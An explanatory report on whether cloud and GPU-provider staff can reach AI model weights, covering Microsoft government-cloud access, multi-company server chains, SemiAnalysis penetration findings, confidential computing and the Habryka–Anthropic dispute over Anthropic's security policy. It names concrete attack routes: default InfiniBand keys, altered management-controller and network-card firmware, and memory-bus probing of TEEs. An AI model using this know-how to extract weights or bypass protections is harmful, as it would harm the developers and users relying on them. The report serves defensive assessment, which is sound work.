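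The Justice Department chose Microsoft's GCC High partly because department rules allowed only US citizens to help run its systems, unless it granted a waiver. In 2025, department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that China-based engineers had serviced GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

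### Who found the gaps

Journalists exposed the escort arrangement with help from someone who had seen it in use. In the other two cases, the customer or its reviewers found gaps in their information when they asked for it, and the public found out through internal records. Computer Weekly traces some of the Scottish disclosures to requests by Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant. In one reply, the police authority told Sayers that Microsoft "cannot guarantee data sovereignty" for Microsoft 365, meaning the company could not promise to keep the data under UK control.

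All three customers already had documents that dealt with the subject. The Defense and Justice departments had rules on citizenship and reports from outside assessors, but neither gave the engineers' locations. The Scottish police had a contract that allowed Microsoft to send data to any country where the company or its subprocessors operate, but they could not find out how Microsoft would use these terms for overseas access.

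These cases all involve Microsoft, and two of them mainly concern office software, so they provide little evidence about how often operators at other providers can read a rented machine's memory. Governments also leave more public records than private companies do. If a cloud provider refused to tell an AI developer where its engineers work, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

A developer can at least word its questions to avoid the gap in the Pentagon's plan. It could ask the provider to name every country from which anyone, including a contractor or someone telling another person what to type, could have run a command on the provider's hosts in the past year. It could ask separately about emergency access and have both answers written into the contract. If the provider refuses, the developer can follow the ICO's advice to the Scottish Police Authority and assume that every subprocessor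 on the provider's list will handle its data.

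## Hyperscalers and smaller GPU clouds compared

The number of companies whose staff can run commands on an AI developer's server depends on the provider. A hyperscaler controls most of the machine. AWS, for example, designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor and employs the engineers who run both, so it can make a single claim about all three and hire consultants to review it. Smaller GPU clouds usually buy standard servers that contain other companies' firmware and management controllers. Many lease space in another company's data centre, and some rent out servers they don't own.

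*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent GPUs from GPU clouds, also called neoclouds. Hyperscaler customers should therefore also ask who owns the GPUs they are using.

### The companies behind one server

Suppose a developer rents an eight-GPU server from a cloud reseller and has a contract only with that reseller. A second company owns the server, and its engineers maintain it. A third owns the building, and its guards and technicians can walk up to the rack.

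When a company resells another company's GPU capacity, both can end up with control of the same machine. SF Compute, one such reseller, requires suppliers to provide access to the GPU servers' management controllers and to the bare servers with no hypervisor in between, according to its *Cluster Technical Requirements*. If the servers use InfiniBand, a fast network for linking GPU machines, SF Compute also wants access to the software that manages it. The supplier presumably keeps its own access for repairs, so staff at either company could restart the server from a different disk or load new firmware.

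In a chain like this, each company's audit report covers only its own people:

| Company | How its staff could reach the weights | SOC 2 report that covers them | Contract with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Pulling a drive or attaching a device | The building owner's | None |
| Server owner | Management controllers, firmware and repairs | The server owner's, if it has one | None |
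| Cloud brand | Control plane, management controllers and any software it installs | The cloud brand's | Yes |
| AI developer | Its own accounts and keys | The developer's | Employment contracts |

The cloud brand's report will normally carve out the other two companies. The brand may check on them itself, but what it checks varies. Lambda, a GPU cloud, reviews the SOC 2 reports of the data centres it uses, according to its *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025). CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, requires its data-centre landlords to adhere to the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 frameworks, but a landlord could claim to do so without an auditor's report. The reports a developer collects from the three companies should also cover the same building and months.

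If a technician who works for the data center's owner steals the model weights, the developer has no contract with the owner to enforce. The developer has to claim against the cloud provider instead, subject to whatever liability cap the provider's contract sets.

Attestation, by contrast, doesn't depend on who employs the operator. If the processor and GPU pass every check, remote administrators at all three companies face the same encryption, so attestation becomes more useful as the chain of companies gets longer. But a technician at any of the three who can attach equipment to the server's memory may still be able to defeat it.

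### Renting the whole server

Frontier AI developers tend to rent whole servers from GPU clouds and usually give the cloud's staff read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. A customer who rents a whole server installs its own operating system, and the provider runs no hypervisor underneath that could read the server's memory. But how much access the provider's staff keep depends on the service the customer buys.

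Lambda sells dedicated clusters in three forms:

- On a self-managed cluster, Lambda's staff have no standing access through software. The customer can grant access for a limited time.
- On a co-managed cluster, Lambda keeps limited access so that it can run the machines, and the customer can revoke it at any time.
- With managed Kubernetes, only Lambda can administer the servers, and customers use them through accounts with restricted permissions.

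In all three, the hardware is dedicated to one customer. Fluidstack also gives each customer separate hardware, but its *Security built for high-stakes AI* advertises that its engineers "maintain and monitor your cluster directly". A customer therefore can't tell from the term "single-tenant" whether the provider's staff can access the machine, only that other customers can't use it.

Even on a self-managed cluster, Lambda installs the management-controller firmware and sets the controllers' passwords before handing over the machines. The customer can change those passwords, but this wouldn't remove a hidden account in altered firmware.

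Someone who restarted the server through its management controller could read any unencrypted disks, but the customer would probably notice the interruption. The customer would have more trouble noticing altered firmware that an operator loaded during a scheduled repair, when they expected the server to be down. On some servers, malicious firmware on the controller can also read main memory directly.

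Lambda encrypts stored data with a key unique to each cluster, but by default it doesn't encrypt traffic between the storage and the servers. The weights cross the network whenever a server loads them, so anyone who controlled a switch could copy them without logging in to the server. Customers can prevent this by encrypting the files themselves. The overview doesn't make clear whether Lambda keeps a copy of the storage key, so customers should also ask about that.

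Many GPU servers also contain a small computer in the network card. NVIDIA's BlueField cards have their own processor, memory and operating system, and cloud providers use them to route traffic and keep customers apart. In the default mode, anyone with full administrator rights on the server, including a customer who rents the whole machine, can reach the card's processor and replace its software. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found that this was possible on at least one host.

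Reinstalling the server's operating system leaves the card's software unchanged. One customer could alter that software, and the next customer's traffic would pass through it, though even an honest provider might not know. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks access to the card from the server, and Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers also reinstall the card's software between customers.

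NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* sets security requirements for AI clouds. Clouds must keep management controllers on a restricted network that staff can enter only through a secured intermediary server. They must also wipe drives and GPU memory between customers. But NVIDIA accepts a SOC 2 Type 1 report, so a cloud can meet the audit requirement without an auditor testing whether its controls worked over time.

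### GPU marketplaces

On a marketplace, the machine's owner may be a company the customer has never heard of, or a private individual. Vast.ai matches customers with such owners and runs each customer's software in a container, a package that shares the host machine's operating system. Containers help separate customers from each other, but whoever administers that operating system can normally read the files and memory of every container on it.

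Vast.ai argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have "limited incentive" to access customers' data because earning trust on the platform takes time, they would put their reputation at risk, and finding valuable data takes effort. NCC Group made a similar argument about AWS employees, but they would also have to get past technical barriers that a marketplace host doesn't face. The risk to a host's reputation is small if nobody can tell that it copied a file. For the same reason, Vast.ai's six years without a major incident provide little reassurance about copying.

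Using many hosts increases the risk. If one host in 100 copied customers' files, a developer who used 50 hosts chosen at random would have about a 40% chance of using at least one that did.

Vast.ai's Secure Cloud option limits customers to machines run by data-centre companies. These companies must have at least an ISO 27001 certificate and sign a data-processing agreement, and Vast.ai checks their ownership and source of funds. Customers don't automatically learn who the companies are. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, describe renting a machine in Czechia and having to guess its owner from its internet address. Vast.ai offers to show a company's certificates to customers whose compliance teams require them.

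Vast.ai also has a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The first one covered only three months, and Vast.ai then moved to a twelve-month cycle, according to *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2025). The audit covers Vast.ai's platform, but the people with the most direct access to a customer's data work for the host.

Runpod's Secure Cloud gets its GPUs from data-centre partners, while its Community Cloud gets them from a network of vetted outside hosts, according to Sacra, a company-research firm. Runpod has stopped accepting new Community Cloud hosts, according to Plushcap's *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process*.

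Runpod says that its certifications cover its own security management and that the data centres behind Secure Cloud have separate SOC 2 reports. According to Runpod's *Data Processing Agreement*, AWS and the data centres encrypt stored data, so the company whose technicians can reach a drive may also control its key. The agreement also allows Runpod to keep the names of some subprocessors confidential. When Runpod adds one, it tells customers what the company does and where, but they have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn more.

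### What ClusterMAX tests

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes ClusterMAX, the best-known independent rating system for GPU clouds. The firm tests providers' machines, reads their documentation and interviews their customers. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists ten criteria: security, lifecycle, orchestration, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability.

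*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) covers 77 of the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks and awards medals to only 19, including CoreWeave and Nebius (Platinum), Google Cloud and Oracle (Gold), Azure and Lambda (Silver), and Crusoe (Bronze). The medals also reflect price and performance, so customers can't use them to rank providers by how well they restrict their staff.

The ClusterMAX security criteria mainly concern keeping customers apart, and none covers whether an operator can read a customer's memory. *The Platform Layer That Upgrades Your ClusterMAX™ Score*, a guide from the software vendor vCluster, reproduces the criteria, which include isolation stronger than containers, correct InfiniBand keys, a SOC 1 or SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests that cover the fast network between GPUs.

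SemiAnalysis has marked providers down for missing security certificates. In *PaleBlueDot*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel placed the marketplace of that name, which resells five clouds, in the "underperforming" tier partly because it lacked a basic security attestation. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that some providers fell into that tier in the first edition of the rankings because the companies supplying their GPUs had no SOC 2 report.

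The security tests that SemiAnalysis ran from April to July 2026 provide more direct evidence. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt's team examined 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly looking for outdated software and known configuration mistakes. They found serious problems without inventing any new attacks:

- One provider had left a default InfiniBand key active. The testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints on the network, including other customers'.
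- Another gave them a monitoring dashboard that used an all-powerful key. With it they could read logs and performance data from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency.
- A third ran customers on shared Kubernetes machines with software more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one customer run commands in another's account, and demonstrated it on a second account of their own.
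- On one cluster, the provider's own key gave administrator access to every server without a password.

The last finding is direct evidence of operator access, because anyone who obtained that key could read whatever the servers held. The others are indirect evidence, because if an outsider with public tools can read another customer's logs, an employee who knows the system probably can too.

In the third case, one of the other customers on those machines was a company selling access to AI models over the internet. Its users were also exposed to the cloud's weaknesses, though they may not have known the company used that cloud.

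A SOC 2 auditor who samples logins and change approvals could easily miss a wrong InfiniBand key. This helps explain why the ClusterMAX criteria include penetration tests by firms that understand these networks.

The study's title accuses "most" neoclouds, but its examples come from individual providers and don't establish how common each fault is. The providers also supplied the clusters for testing. One blamed a missing key on the rush to get the machines ready, so its ordinary clusters may be better. Others may have prepared theirs with extra care, in which case their ordinary clusters could be worse. In every case, the provider confirmed a fix or the testers verified one before their 90-day deadline. The hyperscalers had faults too. Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than SemiAnalysis's recommended minimum in both environments tested.

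### Providers side by side

The table compares what providers offer customers who want to check staff access. The SOC 2 details for Nebius and Crusoe come from Spheron, a competitor, so customers should confirm them in the providers' SOC 2 reports. "Not found" means the item doesn't appear on the provider's public security pages cited here, and a dash means the answer is undetermined.

| Provider | Audit reports and scope | Public outside review | CPU and GPU attestation | Promise on staff access | Audit rights |
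|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates | NCC Group, on the design of Nitro and EKS | NitroTPM, signed by AWS, including on GPU machines; AMD SEV-SNP on some machines | Service Terms: no technical means of access on Nitro machines | Through AWS's own auditors |
| Azure | SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates | ClusterMAX Silver | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX; GPU — | Contract: only staff who need access | Independent audit if reports fall short |
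| Google Cloud | SOC 2 Type 2 for listed services, over twelve months | NCC Group, on Confidential Space and other services; ClusterMAX Gold | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Contract: only staff who need access | Customer or independent auditor, where privacy law requires it |
| CoreWeave | SOC 2 Type 2 for whole servers and Kubernetes; ISO 27001, 27017 and 27018 | ClusterMAX Platinum | Not found | — | — |
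| Nebius | SOC 2 Type 2 for its AI cloud and two other products | ClusterMAX Platinum | — | — | — |
| Lambda | SOC 2 Type 2 for security and availability | ClusterMAX Silver | Not found | Datasheet: no access through software unless the customer grants it or buys managed Kubernetes | — |
| Crusoe | SOC 2 Type 2; scope — | ClusterMAX Bronze | — | — | — |
| Runpod | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 for its own operations | — | Not found | Data agreement: staff sign confidentiality agreements | Customer or its auditor, if Runpod's information proves insufficient |
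| Vast.ai | SOC 2 Type 2 for its platform | ClusterMAX 2.0 Bronze | Not found | — | — |

AWS makes the strongest promise in the table. Lambda's promise is also specific, but it appears in a datasheet, so a customer should ask for it in the contract. Lambda's SOC 2 report leaves out the confidentiality category, which NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds include.

Runpod's audit clause, unlike AWS's, lets customers or their own auditors inspect premises, but customers must first produce documents showing that Runpod's information is insufficient. They must also pay all the costs, and Runpod may need a landlord's permission to let them into the data centre. Like audit rights under the GDPR, the clause covers personal data but usually not model weights.

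### Confidential machines from smaller clouds

Some small providers offer better evidence about GPUs than AWS does. Verda, a European GPU cloud, rents confidential machines with NVIDIA's B300, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. According to Verda's *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*, AMD's hardware signs a report on the processor, NVIDIA's signs one on the GPU, and customers can check both with standard tools. Neither chip maker runs Verda's servers, whereas AWS signs the NitroTPM evidence for its own GPU machines.

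A sceptical customer can try Verda's attestation on a single-GPU machine for $2.78 an hour before signing a large contract. The customer should find out who supplies the virtual firmware and virtual TPM, and whether customers can rebuild them from source. Verda doesn't yet offer confidential training across several servers.

The TEE.fail attack recovered secret keys by probing the memory connection, so Verda overstates the protection when it says that such probing would recover only ciphertext.

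Other small providers have moved in the same direction. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GMI* that GMI has added confidential computing on H100 and H200 machines, although they found its cluster "frankly unusable".

COCOON takes the idea furthest by running AI models on machines that belong to its network's participants. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* describes a confidential virtual machine that checks its GPU at start-up and doesn't run if the check fails. The connection's certificate doesn't contain the GPU evidence, but a user who verifies the virtual machine's software knows that it includes this check. A hash of the model's files also lets the user confirm which model is running. These checks give users good evidence about the software but almost none about the machine's physical security, because its owner can keep it at home and attach anything to it.

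A developer who rents a whole server could combine the two approaches by running its own hypervisor and keeping the weights inside a confidential virtual machine. It could then build the virtual firmware itself, removing one of the main reasons customers have to trust the provider on Azure and Google Cloud. The weights would stay encrypted even if an operator used the management controller to replace the hypervisor. The provider would have to enable the right hardware settings, and the GPU might need special firmware from NVIDIA. Few customers have the staff to set this up, and it would not stop a technician with the right equipment.

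Large customers may have more control over physical security at a GPU cloud than at a hyperscaler. AWS's EC2 customers waive any right to physically access its servers. Lambda offers a locked cage or walled room, lets the customer control who gets a badge, and allows cameras inside and guards assigned by the customer. A developer renting hundreds of servers could therefore have its own guard watch each repair. Someone renting one GPU through a marketplace may not know which company owns the building.

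## Model weights on rented machines and the dispute over Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as through its own service. All three companies also develop AI models, so they have a commercial reason to want the Claude weights held on their machines. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had probably broken its own security policy by putting the weights there.

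Most evidence about operators concerns an employee who acts against the company's wishes, but Habryka had in mind a theft ordered by the company's own executives. Some of the usual evidence gives much less assurance against such a theft. A rule that two engineers must approve every change offers little protection if their boss tells them both to approve it, and management writes the system description that a SOC 2 auditor examines. Contracts may offer better protection, because a court could treat an executive's order as the company's own act more easily than it could a rogue engineer's theft.

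### Habryka's argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Versions before February 2026 required sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025. ASL-3 is partly meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

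Habryka argued in five steps:

1. An AI developer's weights are no more secure than the machines of the companies that host them.
2. Anthropic promised that ASL-3 would protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, which include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
4. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
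5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred the third step from the many cloud regions where the providers offer Claude. A provider can forward requests from one region to servers in another, so a list of regions doesn't show exactly where the weights are. For the fourth step, Habryka suggested that staff could alter the access logs or redirect a new Claude server's traffic to a different machine. Habryka also doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in the data centres or entry logs it could trust. The fifth step is plausible for an ordinary server, and physical attacks published in 2025 make it plausible for many TEEs too.

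Habryka thought a theft was unlikely, with about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had made a promise it wasn't keeping. Habryka was also unsure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, because the fear of theft might discourage companies from racing to build ever more expensive models.

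The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. If getting caught would destroy a fraction *L* of Microsoft's value, the theft pays when

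$$0.1 \times L < 0.3 \times 0.1,$$

or when *L* is below 30%. A company could plausibly survive a scandal with a smaller loss than that, but the sum leaves out the prison sentences that Hodak also mentioned. Habryka replied that executives do sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Hodak's argument is a good reason to worry less about a theft. It doesn't show that Anthropic kept its promise, because the policy didn't limit the promise to attackers with a strong motive.

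### What the policy promised

In version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees".

A footnote to "internal employees" limited the promise by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard, defining them as people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its public history of the policy.

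Whether the change was minor depends on who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, and perhaps its contractors. Habryka estimated that the footnote would then exclude 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 if it also covered the cloud providers' staff. The wording favours the narrower reading, since the footnote is attached to "internal employees" and Anthropic justifies the exclusion in its changelog by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft".

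The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". So the standard still applied to weights on AWS, but it's unclear from this clause whether AWS's staff count as attackers.

The cloud companies may fit better under another exclusion, for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a physical theft wouldn't need such an attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations. But the exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, and Google employs a team, Project Zero, to find such flaws. Anthropic could have reasonably argued that Google was on the list, but its employees relied on the insider footnote instead.

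### Replies from Anthropic and others

Two Anthropic employees answered under Habryka's post: Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky. Another commenter there defended AWS's controls, and Dave Kasten had defended cloud security more generally in a separate LessWrong discussion. They disputed different parts of the argument:

| Reply | What it disputes | What an outsider could check |
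|---|---|---|
| Clinton: ASL-3 protections cover every cloud | The conclusion that Anthropic broke its policy | Very little, because Clinton could not discuss specific partnerships |
| Karnofsky: this threat is outside the policy | That Anthropic promised protection from these attackers | The policy's wording |
| Commenter on AWS: being near a server doesn't give staff access to its data | That physical access is enough | AWS's published design and NCC Group's review of it |
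| Kasten: TEEs and site security protect the weights | That a team could get to the machines and extract the weights | Attestation evidence, if Anthropic or its hosts released it |

Clinton wrote that "cloud environments are no different" from Anthropic's other environments and that the company had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern, and added comments off the record. In the public part of that reply, Clinton addressed what the policy covers but not whether a provider could take the weights.

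Clinton's first statement could be true even if the weights aren't protected from the company hosting them. The ASL-3 controls that Anthropic outlined in October 2024 include requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Anthropic can apply both to its own accounts on AWS, but neither would stop a technician from opening the server. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model over the network would take more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. The limit wouldn't slow someone with equipment attached to the server, because they don't need the network.

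Karnofsky argued that Habryka's scenario was "out of scope for our RSP" and read "insider" more broadly, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Karnofsky wrote that people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and that companies already have good reason to vet them and keep their numbers small. Karnofsky was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and didn't think theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk. In its changelog, Anthropic makes the related argument that large numbers of people are more likely to get access to an unguarded model through a jailbreak (prompting that gets around its safeguards) than through stolen weights.

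This is a reasonable view of the danger. A large cloud company that stole Claude would probably use it to improve its own products and have no reason to give it to terrorists. But this doesn't explain why the policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered. Another commenter pointed out that outside criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account. If the standard gives little protection against people with access, it may also give less against the criminals it does cover.

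Habryka then asked whether the chief executive of a rival company would count as an insider. If so, Anthropic could apparently send that person unencrypted weights with a request not to use them, and still comply with the policy. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would treat misuse of its weights as a security incident even if the standard didn't cover the attacker. Karnofsky also clarified that "sophisticated insiders" was meant to refer to people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had such access.

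That clarification weakened Anthropic's defence. Most data-centre managers and technicians presumably have no authorised access to the weights, so the exclusion no longer applies to them. Anthropic's compliance then depends on whether these people could extract the weights anyway. Karnofsky guessed that this would be "quite difficult" but was "not personally confident of that". By the end, the two sides disagreed about whether data-centre staff could get the weights, which any cloud customer would want to check, and neither side had public evidence that could settle it.

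### The appeal to Nitro and TEEs

The commenter who defended AWS cited the company's claim that no employee can access customer data, and NCC Group's finding of "no gaps" in the Nitro System that would undermine AWS's claims. This evidence applies to an engineer working through AWS's administrative tools, but not to Habryka's scenario, because NCC's review left out physical security. Habryka conceded that nobody can simply walk up to a server and copy the weights, but thought that even a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could manage it.

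Kasten asked which specific attack would get past the many safeguards that cloud companies combine. As Kasten understood it, the weights were in a locked-down TEE that received decryption keys only when it needed them, inside a building designed to limit what insiders can do. The same companies also host top-secret work for the US government. Habryka replied that Claude appeared to run in ordinary data centres as well, so security at the top-secret sites was weak evidence about the others.

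Kasten was right that Habryka hadn't shown how an attack on Claude's actual servers would work, but Habryka couldn't easily have done so because Anthropic doesn't publish how it protects the weights at each host. This also makes Kasten's description of the TEE hard to check. If the description is accurate, attestation could confirm much of it but couldn't rule out a physical attack. Kasten also mentioned that the cloud companies employ former government hackers who are used to attacking well-defended systems, which supports Habryka's argument.

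### The design paper and RAND's security levels

Habryka also cited the June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that ordinary data centres didn't yet have the protection it describes. The paper sets out how to design a secure system for running models and doesn't describe Anthropic's own servers, so it is only indirect evidence. It states that the three large clouds' confidential-computing products make "some of the guarantees" its design needs from a provider. For restrictions on operators, which it describes as difficult to verify, the only outside check it cites is NCC's review of Nitro.

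The paper is more useful on a question that neither side discussed in detail: who holds the key to the encrypted weights. It compares three arrangements:

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| In the cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, and may already support TEEs | The provider could bypass the access policy and decrypt the weights |
| On a machine the developer controls | Nobody at the cloud provider can change the policy | The developer has to secure the keys, the connection and the attestation checks |
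| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, because some TEEs have no lasting storage |

If Anthropic used the first arrangement, an executive at the provider might not need to send anyone into the data centre.

RAND effectively calls for the third arrangement at the top two of its five security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say these levels are for models with dangerous capabilities and should withstand attackers from leading state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when it is available, and wants the TEE to resist physical attacks. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't promise that resistance, so a developer that relies on their chips would also need tight control of the building.

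At SL5, RAND also recommends that the developer employ experts to look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. On a rented machine, the cloud provider owns some of those components, so the experts would need its permission. A developer may even want to keep the weights of a model at this level from its own staff, from the start of training.

ASL-3 didn't require SL4, so Anthropic could lack some of these protections without breaking its policy. But a developer without most of them probably couldn't resist an espionage team working for its own host.

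### How the policy changed in 2026

Karnofsky had promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the disputed list of attackers. It mentions insiders, such as employees and contractors, in a recommendation about much more capable models, but doesn't say whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

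Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The new version of the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that theft won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Karnofsky's view of the risk, and a theft by Google or Microsoft wouldn't obviously weaken that argument.

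The recommended security for more dangerous models is much stricter, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", except that companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If such a regime bound Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a developer would not need to plan for their executives ordering the theft of its weights. It would still have to plan for a technician at one of them who secretly worked for a foreign government.

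Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps these recommendations on theft. The new wording is easier to comply with and harder for outsiders to test. Habryka could compare a named type of attacker with the companies that host Claude, but a critic of the new policy has to show that an argument isn't strong and may not be able to read the full argument.

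Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the rewrite, that putting the ASL-3 standard in place "did prove feasible". Habryka could accept that Anthropic met the standard as its staff read it and still think the company broke the promise in the text.

### Relying on the provider and the developer

People outside Anthropic who want to know how safe Claude's weights are have to trust both Anthropic's reports and the evidence from its hosts that those reports partly rely on. Suppose a host has a serious weakness, Anthropic has a 50% chance of learning about it from the host's evidence, and Anthropic would publish half of the weaknesses it learned about. The public would then have a 25% chance of hearing about it.

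In July 2026, Anthropic said that companies hosting its data or infrastructure must accept additional contract terms, keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These assurances are much the same as those any large cloud customer can get, and they have the same limits.

Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports. Its February 2026 report has an appendix on the security of model weights, next to one it redacted completely. The policy lets Anthropic redact details for reasons including trade secrets, public safety and its contracts with other companies. These reasons are sensible but could easily apply to the details that would show how well a host protects the weights.

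Outside reviewers receive a fuller version of the Risk Report than the public does, with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They may comment on whether the public version's other redactions are justified. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. Reviewers should have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but may know little about data-centre security. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't assess the results.

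Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to look for misuse. Finding a gap at a host would probably be harder, because Anthropic doesn't run the host's systems. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since it could have kept quiet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of the company after reading the report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

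Other AI developers have shown that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on such accounts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, part of which runs in Google's data centres, and Cohere's encrypted service let users check attestation evidence. Both systems are mainly meant to protect users' prompts, but a developer could publish similar evidence about the machines that hold its weights without revealing the weights.

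Habryka accepted that Anthropic had to keep some details secret, but Anthropic could also answer some of his concerns without helping attackers much. It could say, with a yes or no, whether its security standard covers the staff and executives of its hosts, whether any host runs the key service for the weights, and whether an outside team with physical access has ever tried to extract the weights.
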